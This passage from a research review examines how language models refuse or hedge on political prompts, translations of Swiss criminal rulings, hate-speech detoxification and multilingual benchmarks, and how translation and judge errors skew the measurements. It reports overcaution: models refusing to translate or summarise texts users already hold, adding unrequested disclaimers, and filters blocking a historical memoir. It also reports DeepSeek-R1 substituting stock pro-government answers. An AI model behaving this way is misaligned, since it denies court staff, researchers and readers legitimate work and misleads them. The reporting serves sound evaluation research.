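The researchers also estimated what the models would have answered instead of refusing. A model that begins a refusal still gives some probability to each point on the scale, so they calculated the average answer implied by those probabilities and scored it by how close it was to the survey average, with 1 for a perfect match. The withheld answers scored 0.718 and the answers that models gave freely scored 0.690, a difference of less than a tenth of a point on the 1-to-4 answer scale. The two groups also contain different questions, and the difference in average scores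 disappeared on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions. Training fairly clearly made the models refuse more, but it is much less clear that the withheld answers were better.

### Law, neutrality and intent

Some one-sided refusals reflect legal requirements. China's 2023 rules on generative AI ban content that incites subversion, endangers national security or harms the country's image. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* counts 611 services that had registered by November 2025. The regulator has publicly described how companies changed their filters during a 2025 campaign.

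Pan and Xu tested whether something other than these rules could explain the refusals. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't just weaker or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, released before the rules took effect, refused far less than the later Chinese models, but it also came from a university, which might explain the difference. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals. A refusal that the law requires is still one-sided for a user who wants to criticise the government.

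A developer may instead want its model to stay out of politics, but that policy is neutral only if the model applies it to everyone. The Oversight Board found that some models refused to write a flyer criticising Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general rule against criticising named leaders, but wrote one about Trump or King Charles. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable evidence of why a model refused. Neutrality is an even weaker reason for refusing to translate a flyer someone else wrote.

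Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. They gave seven models 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, then asked the models whether they could answer questions about each prompt's topic. They reasoned that a bare topic can't do much harm, so a model that still refuses must be avoiding the politics. Refusal rates fell from 37.4% to 7.0% for GPT-4o, from 32.5% to 0.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 25.8% to 11.8% for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

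Llama 3.1 8B had the highest remaining refusal rate, 26.7%, but that rate excludes the 87% of its responses that were irrelevant or repeated the prompt. Refusals made up only 3.5% of all its responses. The method can't show that the other refusals were about safety, because a model may agree to discuss Tibet and then decline the first real question about it.

A model's answers can also lean towards a government without its developer deciding that they should. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, reports that an open model became more positive about China's leaders and institutions after additional training on Chinese state-coordinated media. The experiment examined answers rather than refusals, but a model could plausibly learn from its training text which subjects people avoid.

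Tests of a model's output can show that it refuses one side more often, but rarely why. The clearest exceptions are refusals that come from software around the model. For four of the 12 blocked topics in the DeepSeek audit, the error "Content Exists Risk" appeared before the model had written anything. Somebody must have chosen to install that filter, though the message doesn't identify who requested it or which words triggered it. The other eight topics returned blank responses, which could also have been caused by a technical fault.

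## How translated prompts and automatic judges affect the scores

Many of the gaps between languages described so far were measured with translated prompts and a judge model that labelled the responses. Such a gap may come from the model being tested, the translation or the judge. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. They counted each language version of a dataset separately and found that 56% were translated from English, 36% were written by people in the language itself, and 8% were partly adapted.

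### One gap, three causes

Suppose an over-refusal test includes a photographer's question, "How do I shoot a speaker at a rally without a flash?" The model suggests camera settings when asked in English, but its response to the German version is scored as a refusal. This could happen in three ways.

| Cause | German prompt | Model's reply | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Correct, with "Fotos schießen" (take photos) | Declines | Refusal |
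| Translation | Wrong, with "erschießen" (shoot dead) | Declines | Refusal |
| Judge | Correct | Says "unfortunately I can't tell how dark it will be", then suggests settings | Refusal |

Only the first is over-refusal, but the recorded result is the same each time.

Small translation and judging errors add up. Imagine 1,000 harmless prompts and a model that refuses 5% of harmless requests in both English and German. The German translation accidentally makes 60 prompts harmful, and the model rightly refuses 54 of them. It also refuses 47 of the 940 that are still harmless. The judge then wrongly labels 36 of the 899 remaining replies as refusals. The measured refusal rate is 13.7% in German and 5% in English, although the model is equally strict in both. Errors can also hide a real gap, for instance if the judge misses German refusals.

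### Translation errors in ordinary benchmarks

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, measured how much mistranslation affects tests of knowledge and reasoning. They studied EU20, a set of five English tests machine-translated with DeepL into 20 European languages. In each of nine languages, a professional linguist read 25 items, highlighted the errors, and classified each as an error of accuracy or style and as major or minor.

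Some translation errors changed the question. In a French item about morals, "Wrong" was translated as "Faux", which means false. A Danish item asked about stopping time instead of stopping distance, and a Slovenian maths problem turned feet into metres, which spoiled the calculation.

The researchers then gave automatic judges the same job and used F1 to score how well each judge's marks matched the human ones. F1 combines the share of human marks that the judge found with the share of the judge's marks that matched a human one, and a perfect match scores 1. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.55, ranging from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages, while Mistral Large, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 scored between 0.13 and 0.23. GPT-5.2 found 44% of the errors that people marked. Some of the mismatch came from judges highlighting slightly different words than the linguists did. Each language also had only one linguist,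 so the researchers could not measure how closely two people would have agreed.

Thellmann and colleagues compared how eight models answered translated items with and without translation errors, as marked by the judges. They adjusted for the language, the test, the model, faults in the English original and whether the model had solved the item in English. Models were 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points less likely to answer an item correctly if it had at least one error, depending on which judge had marked the errors. Among items that the model had solved in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. GPT-5.2 marked errors in 63% of cases, which implies an overall loss of about 4.3 points. These associations don't show that translation errors caused the drop, because a complicated sentence may be harder both to translate and to answer.

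Removing the estimated effect of the errors barely changed the models' ranking. That is reassuring for a maths test, where a mistranslation usually just makes an item harder. In an over-refusal test, a mistranslation can raise the refusal rate by making a prompt harmful, or lower it by garbling the alarming word. The effect would differ between cautious and permissive models, so their ranking could change. Rankings on political tests do vary with the language. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared five models on the Political Compass, four or five of the ten pairwise rankings reversed between English and either Spanish or French, though some of the models were nearly tied.

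### Political scores that come from the format

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tried to measure how much of a Political Compass score comes from the way researchers give the test. They tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages. Testing every combination of language, introduction, instruction, answer format and answer order would have taken too many runs, so they drew 300 combinations spread evenly across the options. To avoid random variation from sampling answers, they read the probability the model assigned to each one.

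Under the weights given earlier, a model that always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", would look firmly libertarian. The researchers report the same distance from the centre, but in the authoritarian direction. To cancel the effect of position and labels, they reversed the order of the options, the letters or numbers attached to them, or both, and averaged the results. A model that follows only position or letters then scores at the centre of the map.

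A score near the centre is therefore ambiguous. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre, but its most likely answer to 79% of the economic statements was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". Half of its economic answers leaned left and half leaned right, as they would by chance. For the largest Gemma model, 71% leaned left. A developer looking for a neutral model could easily choose Gemma 3 1B based on its score, even though its answers barely depended on what the statements said.

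Changing the language often moved a score by about 0.5 to 0.8 units. Helwe and colleagues had found an average distance of 3.15 units. The two figures measure spread differently, but some of the earlier distance was probably noise that averaging over many formats removes. Debevc and colleagues attribute the remaining shifts to translation and to how models handle particular words, rather than separate political outlooks. Their evidence is that a model told to play a certain role, such as a left-wing libertarian, usually stayed in that part of the map in every language. But a model could play every role correctly and still lean a little differently by default in Slovenian. The researchers acknowledge that independently validated translations would help settle the cause of the shifts.

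### Replies that neither refuse nor answer

A model can have a low refusal rate because it wrote nonsense. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small models on 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each reply as refused, complied or unclear, where "unclear" covers empty, off-topic or incoherent replies and those in the wrong language.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
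|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |

Llama did not refuse 93 of the Somali prompts, but it complied with only 12 of them. For all four models, most of the replies that weren't refusals were unclear. Qwen refused 25 of the 29 Somali prompts it answered intelligibly, or 86%, which is much closer to its English refusal rate than its rate across all the Somali prompts is. The "complied" label also overstates compliance, since only nine of the 30 replies with that label were coherent Somali, all of them from Gemma.

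Dahir also sent the models 50 harmless Somali prompts. Llama refused none of them, a perfect score on an over-refusal test, but gave a helpful reply to only one. Qwen refused 12% and helped with none, Aya refused 34% and helped with 2%, and Gemma refused 4% and helped with 32%. These are small models from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems, but any test that counts only refusals will miss replies that don't refuse but don't help either.

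*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its scoring. Its prompts cover ten countries, with one language each, and two native speakers per country made the final selection. The benchmark scores each reply to a harmful prompt as unsafe, as a proper refusal, or as irrelevant or incoherent. The ten leading models tested almost never gave irrelevant or incoherent replies.

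Among the 27 models built for particular countries, those that gave fewer unsafe answers tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent ones (a correlation of −0.81), which the researchers call "comprehension-masked safety". Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because the shares of the three response types must add up to 100%. Stronger evidence comes from the seven models that gave unsafe answers less than 35% of the time, four of which produced more irrelevant or incoherent replies than refusals. CroissantLLM, a French-English model, gave unsafe answers only 8% of the time but scored near chance on a general knowledge test.

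XL-SafetyBench doesn't measure over-refusal, but its scoring would suit an over-refusal test, where incoherent replies make a model look permissive instead of safe.

### Judges that read some languages badly

Human labels matched those of the main judge, GPT-5.2, on 82.9% of a sample of 700 replies that Choi and colleagues had collected. A judge that makes mistakes at the same rate in two languages will usually make a real gap between them look smaller than it is, but one that makes more mistakes in one language can create a gap that isn't real.

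Some automatic judges are much worse in certain languages. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) cites a Singaporean test of tools that detect harmful text. One of these, WildGuard, had an F1 of 79% in Singlish, a local creole based on English, and 2% in Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails fell from 67% in Singlish to 0.06% in Chinese, so the problem also affects languages with plenty of text online.

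*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic judges with human labels on 185 responses. Both judges agreed with people more often about whether the model had refused than about whether it had given unsafe help. Refusal rates are therefore probably more reliable than rates of unsafe help, at least for the English, Chinese and Spanish prompts tested.

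A judge can also be more accurate on texts about some groups than others. Debevc and colleagues tested how well their eight models detected hate speech in English. Given one hateful and one harmless text, the models rated the hateful one as more hateful 69% of the time on average when the texts concerned LGBTQ+ people, but only 57% when they concerned women. Guessing would give 50%. An evaluator who used such a model to compare hostility in different parties' speeches could mistake this difference in accuracy for slant.

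Automatic judges sometimes refuse as well. Claude declined to label 34 of the 800 replies in SomaliBench, 22 of them in Somali, and Dahir labelled those by hand.

### Who writes the prompts

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of which test safety. Of the 37, eight use only material originally written in the language being tested, two use only translations from English, and two use only machine-generated text. The other 25 mix these methods, though much of their material starts out in English. Sixteen of the 37 focus on languages with few digital resources, but only seven of those are safety tests. Central Asian languages, Indigenous languages of the Americas and many languages of sub-Saharan Africa barely appear.

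The review also scored each benchmark on how much of its data was native. These scores are rough, because when both reviewers rated the same 12 benchmarks, their agreement on this point was only a little better than chance (a kappa of 0.21).

Only five of the safety benchmarks measure over-refusal systematically, and only two of those, BanglaGuard (in Bengali) and LinguaSafe, test how assistants treat harmless requests outside English. WildGuard's test is in English, RTP-LX counts how often models wrongly flag harmless text as toxic, and CSRT counts how often protective filters block harmless queries. In LinguaSafe, Claude was less likely to give harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but more likely to be oversensitive.

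A long list of languages can also make it easy to overlook missing subjects. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 21 safety resources in Hausa, Swahili and French and found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili.

Translating a safety test can introduce the faults the test is meant to measure. Mustafa and Wu report that the team behind SafetyBench, a Chinese and English test, first tried translating it with ChatGPT, but switched to Baidu Translate because ChatGPT refused some unsafe items and altered some unsafe answers. The team later dropped the "Sensitive Topics" category because the right answers to political questions differed between Chinese and English. Newer models may refuse fewer translations. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 300 harmful prompts into Chinese, it declined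 one.

### What each remedy can fix

Prompts written by native speakers avoid translation errors and reflect how people phrase things. Mustafa and Wu report that models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian. But writing native prompts takes a lot of resources and doesn't guarantee a representative sample. AfriHate, which covers 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions, and about two-thirds of the contributors to the Arabic test AraSafe came from Egypt. Prompts written separately for each language also differ in content, so they are better for finding faults within a language than for comparing languages.

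Correcting translations is cheaper. Professional translators proofread the ten-language safety test in *All Languages Matter* (2023) twice for $3,000. In LinguaSafe, combining machine translation, rewriting by a model and human correction cut the Bengali error rate from 71% to 12%.

Translating a prompt back into English is an even easier check, but it misses errors that the second translation undoes. For example, if "Wrong" is mistranslated into French as "Faux" ("false"), it could easily come back as "Wrong".

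Automatic checks can also distort the sample. Zhou and colleagues started with 300 harmful prompts and kept 190 after checking their structure and meaning. None of the 45 copyright prompts passed, and only three of the 20 chemical and biological ones did, mostly because the judge returned no verdict on the others. The judge also labeled 24 English copyright prompts as having lost their original meaning, although nobody had changed them.

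Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes, but a majority vote among three models that read Tamil badly isn't worth much. Evaluators can do better by having people label a sample of replies in each language. If $R$ is the refusal rate the judge reports, $s$ the share of real refusals it catches, and $f$ the share of other replies it wrongly calls refusals, then the real refusal rate is

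$$q = \frac{R - f}{s - f}$$

In the German example, $R$ is 13.7%, $s$ is 100% and $f$ is 4%, which gives 10.1%. This removes the judge's errors, but 5.1 points of the gap with English remain because of the translation.

A second, independent translation of each prompt would show how much of the remaining gap between languages depends on wording. If two German versions produced refusal rates of 6% and 10%, a five-point gap with English would be weak evidence that the model treats the two languages differently. The translators need to be independent because two machine translation systems may make the same mistake.

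For over-refusal, the most efficient check may be to have a German speaker read the replies that the judge marked as refusals, along with their prompts. In the example, that means 137 cases out of 1,000. The reader would discard the 54 harmful prompts and the 36 answers mislabelled as refusals, leaving 47 real over-refusals, about the same rate as in English. They would also need to read a sample of the other replies, in case the judge missed some refusals.

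Tests of translation avoid part of this problem. A Polish politician's speech is already in Polish, so evaluators need to translate only the short instruction that goes with it. Judging becomes harder, however, because the automatic judge has to compare texts in two languages and may misinterpret one of them.

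## Refusals and warnings when translating a given text

Models refuse to translate some texts even though the user already has them, and they add disclaimers to many more translations. The most careful measurements come from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, where refusals and warnings repeatedly disrupted work on criminal cases. Wuhrmann and colleagues, one of whom works at the court, built TF-RefusalBench to measure how often models refuse or add warnings.

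### From 100 passages to 5,200 prompts

The researchers started with more than 15,000 public rulings from the court's criminal division. They kept the 648 paragraphs that were over 1,000 characters long and contained at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms. Three models compared these paragraphs in pairs by the severity of the harm described. The researchers combined the results into a ranking and kept the top 100, of which 89 concern sexual content or minors and 11 concern physical violence.

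OR-Bench's hard subset has a weakness, which is that it consists of prompts that earlier models refused. Ranking passages by severity avoids this weakness, though not completely, because the researchers justified stopping at 100 passages partly by showing that refusals and disclaimers became rare further down the ranking.

The 100 passages were originally in German (71) or French (29). Grok 4.3 translated each one so that every passage was available in German, French, Italian and English, making 400 texts in total. The researchers chose Grok because most mainstream models refused to translate some of the passages.

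Each text then appears in 13 prompts. A German text, for example, can go into French, Italian or English, with the instruction in either German or the target language, which makes six translation prompts. The same combinations make six summary prompts, and a German summary with a German instruction makes a seventh. The total is

$$100 \times 4 \times (6 + 7) = 5{,}200$$

of which 2,400 prompts ask for a translation and 2,800 for a summary. The instruction is a single plain sentence, such as "Translate the following passage into French", and doesn't mention the court. Each model received every prompt three times.

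### Few refusals, many disclaimers

Wuhrmann and colleagues tested five models that anyone can download. The table gives the percentage of responses that at least two of three LLM judges labelled as a refusal or as containing a disclaimer.

| Model | Refused to translate | Translated with a disclaimer | Refused to summarise | Summarised with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
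| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2 | 26.5 | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gemma almost never refused to translate, but it added a disclaimer to more than a quarter of its translations, so it produced the fewest translations without added comments. A clerk can delete a disclaimer that calls the passage disturbing, but an automated system might file it with the translation. The researchers also worry that such comments could look like an attempt to influence how court staff see a case.

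Llama and GPT-OSS refused translation requests less often than summary requests, though the difference was large only for GPT-OSS. Wuhrmann and colleagues conclude that models add disclaimers to translations more often than to summaries. Their figures support this for Llama and Gemma, but Apertus added disclaimers more often to summaries.

These rates describe the worst passages the researchers could find. Most of the court's rulings contain nothing sensitive, so its staff would see refusals much less often. Telling Llama that it was working for the court reduced its refusals. Modifying the model eliminated them but also made its safeguards against harmful requests much weaker.

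The refusal labels are probably reliable, since the three judges agreed on them almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.98 for Llama's translations). Agreement on disclaimers was lower, at 0.80, and the researchers did not check either label against human ratings. The judges also saw only the first 1,500 characters of each response, so they would have missed any warning at the end of a longer translation, and the true disclaimer rates may be higher.

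The researchers dropped a third label, sanitisation (deliberately leaving out or softening explicit details), because the judges didn't agree on it well enough. Kappa was 0.40 for summaries and 0.05, barely better than chance, for translations. The researchers blame the definition, because any summary leaves things out and a judge can't easily tell softening from ordinary shortening. That explanation is less convincing for translations, which shouldn't leave anything out. The judges hardly ever applied the label to translations (about 0.2% of Llama's), and when a label is that rare, a few disagreements can pull kappa close to zero. Models may therefore seldom sanitise translations, or the judges may have been bad at noticing it.

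### Source, target and prompt language

The same cases appear in all four languages, so the test can show which language affects the results. The next table gives rates by target language for the models that often refused or added disclaimers.

| Model and response | Into German | Into French | Into Italian | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, refusals (%) | 1.9 | 13.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
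| GPT-OSS, refusals (%) | 6.6 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.3, disclaimers (%) | 11.7 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 12.8 |
| Apertus, disclaimers (%) | 3.9 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 4, disclaimers (%) | 21.4 | 23.4 | 20.2 | 41.2 |

Llama was seven times as likely to refuse when translating into French as into German. All three models that added disclaimers did so most often in English and least often in Italian. Wuhrmann and colleagues suspect that developers apply safety training unevenly across languages, so that each model is most cautious in a different one. They didn't test this, and it doesn't explain why Llama refuses most in French but adds the most disclaimers in English.

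The source language affected Llama's refusal rate less than the target language did, with rates ranging from 4.6% for Italian texts to 8.8% for German ones. For GPT-OSS, the source language had a slightly larger effect than the target language, with rates ranging from 4.7% for French texts to 10.7% for English ones. None of the passages was originally in English or Italian, so part of each difference could come from Grok's translations, which may have made harsh phrases stronger or weaker.

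The effect of the prompt language is easier to trust, because the researchers could change the instruction while keeping the text and target language the same. Llama and GPT-OSS both refused more often when the instruction was in the source language, with the odds of refusal rising by a factor of about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. A 5% chance of refusal would rise to about 8% for Llama and 12% for GPT-OSS. A request to translate a German ruling into French is therefore less likely to be refused if the instruction is in French rather than German. Disclaimers generally followed the same pattern, except in Apertus.

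The instructions in TF-RefusalBench were always in the source or target language, because the researchers considered a third language unrealistic for the court. An editor in an international newsroom could realistically ask in English for a French version of a Dutch speech, but the benchmark doesn't test how a model would respond to such a request.

### Sending the same request again

A model's reaction to a passage also depends partly on chance. Across the five models, 81.1% of prompts produced no refusal or disclaimer in any of the three runs, while 8.2% produced one in a single run, 4.7% in two runs and 6.0% in all three. Wuhrmann and colleagues calculate that chance accounts for 27% of the variation, and that the rest comes from stable differences between prompts and models.

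The 27% share attributed to chance is probably too low. The calculation compares each run with an average of only three runs, including the run itself. The usual correction for small groups multiplies the chance component by 3/2, which raises its share to about 41%.

The counts also show how often a problem comes back. A single run produced a refusal or disclaimer 11.9% of the time on average. For two different runs of the same prompt both to do so, the prompt must be among the 6.0% that always did or, with a probability of one in three, among the 4.7% that did twice. So if the first attempt fails, the probability that a second one fails too is about

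$$\frac{6.0 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 4.7}{11.9} \approx 0.64$$

Trying again therefore helps a little more than a third of the time.

### Articles censored in China

The Swiss passages test a model's caution about violence and sex. Models can also avoid subjects for political reasons, as audits of DeepSeek's models have found. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) checked whether this avoidance extends to translation. They collected 10,030 English questions about China, choosing only questions that DeepSeek-R1 censored and three other models did not treat as unsafe, so R1's censorship rate on this set is 100% by design. They also wrote 2,880 new questions, 30 on each of 96 sensitive subjects. For 86 of those subjects, R1 censored more than 90% of the questions.

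R1 rarely declined these questions outright. In 97% of the censored replies to the original set, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. For example, when asked about the historical background to Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times.

The researchers then gave R1 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects and 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but were archived by the media organisation China Digital Times. They asked R1 to summarise the texts and, in a separate experiment, to translate them. They found no censorship in either task. If their check would have detected every case, finding none in 1,965 articles means the true rate for each task is very probably below 0.2%.

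When the researchers translated their questions into other languages, they used GPT-4.1 to classify R1's replies as censored or not. They give no method for the translation and summary experiments, so it is hard to know how well they checked those outputs. If they looked for the same signs as before, they would have noticed a refusal or a stock statement in place of an article, but probably not a translation that omitted a death toll or turned an accusation of corruption into a remark about management problems. They don't report comparing any of the output with the source.

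R1 also received GPT-4o's English translations instead of the original Chinese articles, and GPT-4o may have softened or left out some of the content. The switch to English probably didn't disguise the subject, since R1 censors its answers to English questions too. But a newsroom would normally give the model the original, and this experiment didn't test how R1 would handle it.

The experiments used models that anyone can download, but the companies' own websites can be stricter. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when the researchers ran it themselves, but it censored far more on its official website. A reader who pastes a banned article into a company's chatbot could therefore get a different result from a researcher who runs the downloaded version of the same model.

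The experiment is still good evidence that R1 doesn't block every text on a forbidden subject. It seems to give official answers only when someone asks a question.

### Everyday text and online abuse

Most translation involves much milder material than criminal rulings. Kot, Koszowski and colleagues (2025), in *MultiSlav*, came across refusals while comparing translation systems on Flores-101, a standard set of general sentences. They translated 997 sentences in all 20 directions between English, Czech, Polish, Slovak and Slovene, or 19,940 requests per system. In March 2024, GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 requests (0.55%) and Google's PaLM 2 for 23 (0.12%). Google Translate skipped none.

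Both language models are long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The researchers read all the skipped sentences and found that they touched on subjects such as drugs, explosives, killing and racial stereotypes. One English sentence, which could appear in any news report, said that an apartment exploded when an official arrived. It was translated into Polish, but a content filter blocked its translation into Czech. This could be an effect of the target language, like the one in the Swiss test, or chance.

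Refusals are more common with social media posts, which contain more swearing and insults. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 3% of the posts in a dataset when the prompt only asked for a translation. The rate rose to as much as 8% on two sets of French posts when the researchers added the guidelines human translators had followed. It stayed at 4% or below on football tweets and on a set whose creators had removed explicit material.

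Nishimwe and colleagues think the increase came from the guidelines on profanity, which told the model to keep swear words. They are probably right, but it's not certain, because they added all 12 guidelines at once, including rules on spelling, hashtags and emojis. Llama also failed to translate some fragments, such as a hashtag on its own, so a missing translation doesn't always mean the model refused because of the content. If they are right about the profanity, asking a model for a faithful translation can make it less likely to translate the text at all. Without that instruction, though, another model in the study, Gemma 2 9B, tended to replace swear words with milder ones.

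*Translate, then Detect* measured how much extra translation training can reduce refusals, which are a problem for content moderators who rely on translated posts. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to translate toxic and harmless posts from 17 languages into English, then trained the model on translation examples and repeated the test. Refusals fell in every language. People also checked a sample of posts in five languages that the original model had refused, and the retrained model had translated all of them.

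The check also found errors in the automatic refusal detector. Among the sampled responses it had flagged, all the German and Thai ones were real refusals, compared with only 75% in Malayalam and 40% in Levantine Arabic. The published difference between Arabic and German before the retraining may therefore have been due as much to the detector's errors as to Llama's behavior.

Retraining didn't always make the translations more useful. A toxicity detector got better at separating toxic from harmless posts in only 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text online. A model that no longer refuses can still translate poorly, or soften abuse so much that the detector misses it.

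Some researchers avoid refusals by switching translation tools. To create Hindi training data for *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) sent unsafe examples to Google Cloud Translation, because it usually translates material that language models refuse. This was practical for the 5% of their data that was unsafe, but those examples came from a different translator than the rest.

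### Filters that read only the text

The highest rates of untranslated text come from the war memoir of Osman Agha, an Ottoman subject who spent 11 years as a prisoner in Austria and finished his account in 1724. In *LLMs for Translation*, Tekgürler (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate 755 passages of it from Ottoman Turkish into English, one at a time. Gemini failed to translate 208 of them, and 174 (23% of all the passages) were still untranslated after a second attempt.

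Ottoman Turkish is an extinct written language with few digital resources, so the model might have struggled to understand it. Tekgürler tested this by repeating the experiment with a published German translation of the same memoir. Gemini still left 19% of the German text untranslated, so the memoir's content seems to be the main cause.

Almost all the gaps came from a safety filter that developers can adjust. It rates each text for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexual content, and blocks the request if a rating is too high. About three quarters of the blocked Ottoman passages were flagged for harassment, sometimes along with other categories. In one, soldiers rob and murder Muslim captives, and their own officers shoot at the soldiers to make them stop. The filter flagged this passage for hate speech and harassment, although the writer belonged to the group under attack.

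The filter can block a sentence that the model is able to translate correctly. In one such sentence, Osman Agha describes how his captors took him to a blacksmith's workshop to have shackles fitted. The Ottoman word for a workshop, *kerhâne*, means a brothel in modern Turkish. The filter marked the sentence as sexually explicit and kept the request from reaching Gemini. With the filter off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge".

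Even with the filter off, Gemini wouldn't translate a test sentence in which a 15-year-old girl reports a sexual assault. A strict rule on sexual material involving minors has an obvious purpose, but here it would stop a victim's statement from reaching a lawyer or a court.

Gemini 1.5 is several generations old, and newer versions may behave differently. The difference between a filter and a model still matters for any test. A better instruction won't get a passage through a filter that doesn't take the task into account, but a user who can change the filter's settings can often fix the problem in a minute. Blocked passages are also easier to overlook than written refusals, because software that translates a long document piece by piece may skip an empty result and leave an unnoticed gap.

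### Refusing to rewrite hate speech

Unlike faithful translation, detoxification requires the model to remove the abuse while keeping the rest of the meaning. A refusal is especially hard to justify because the user is asking for a less harmful text. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave nine models tens of thousands of offensive English posts from three datasets and asked for a detoxified version of each. They counted both outright refusals and rewrites with added moral commentary as refusals, so their refusal rates include responses that would count as disclaimers in TF-RefusalBench.

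Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B on one dataset to 32.5% for Mixtral on another. More toxic posts were more likely to be refused, but swear words made little difference. In the dataset with the highest refusal rates, only about 20% of the refused posts contained swear words. Refusals seem to depend more on whom a post attacks than on the words it uses.

To see which groups were involved, the researchers had a model label the subject of each post and compared the refused posts with the whole dataset. For each category $c$ they calculated

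$$R_c = \frac{\text{share of } c \text{ among refused posts}}{\text{share of } c \text{ among all posts}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the models refused posts in the category about as often as posts overall. On average, the ratio in English was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideologies, compared with 0.81 for gender and sex. If a model refused 10% of all posts, a ratio of 1.36 would mean it refused roughly 14% of those about political ideologies.

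Im and colleagues then tested five of the models in five other languages. They write that political ideologies had the highest ratio in all five languages, but in their more detailed account they list only French, Spanish, Chinese and Korean. In German, posts about race and ethnicity stood out most, so politics is a common trigger but not the leading one in every language.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring political slant, but it still isn't very close, because the category combines all ideologies. A model that refused attacks on socialists and conservatives equally often could get the same ratio as one that refused only attacks on socialists. The ratios also don't separate the effect of a post's subject from the effect of how abusive it is. If posts about nationality are more vicious on average, models might refuse them more often for that reason alone.

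Refusal rates varied widely between languages, from 0.44% for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese to more than 40% for Gemma 2 9B in Spanish. The posts came from different datasets, so this doesn't show how much the language itself matters. In a more informative experiment, the researchers machine-translated one of the English datasets into Chinese, asked GPT-4o-mini to detoxify the Chinese posts, and translated the results back. Its refusal rate fell from 11.8% to 1.1%.

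Im and colleagues suspect that models are worse at detecting abuse in Chinese, which fits earlier research on Chinese safety tests. But the translation may also have made some posts milder before GPT-4o-mini received them. A low refusal rate on translated hate speech could therefore mean that the model tolerates hate speech, that it failed to detect it, or that the translation removed it.

### When a given text lowers refusal

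Four of the models in TF-RefusalBench were also in the 60-language test of harmless prompts described earlier. The table compares how often they refused those prompts with how often they refused to translate the Swiss passages.

| Model | Harmless requests in English (%) | Harmless requests in French (%) | Translations of severe passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 36.3 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
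| Apertus 70B | 15.2 | 11.8 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.1 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.7 | 9.6 | 6.4 |

GPT-OSS, Apertus and Gemma refused translations far less often than harmless requests, although the passages describe some of the worst crimes the court deals with. The two tests use different prompts and judges, so the exact differences mean little, but a fivefold drop is too large to dismiss. These models are apparently less likely to refuse when they are only translating someone else's words.

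Llama doesn't fit the pattern, because it refused almost no harmless requests in English but refused 5.4% of the translations into English. It was much stricter in French than in English on both tests. GPT-OSS, however, was slightly stricter in English on the harmless prompts and stricter in French on the translations, so one test doesn't reliably predict which language a model will be stricter in on the other.

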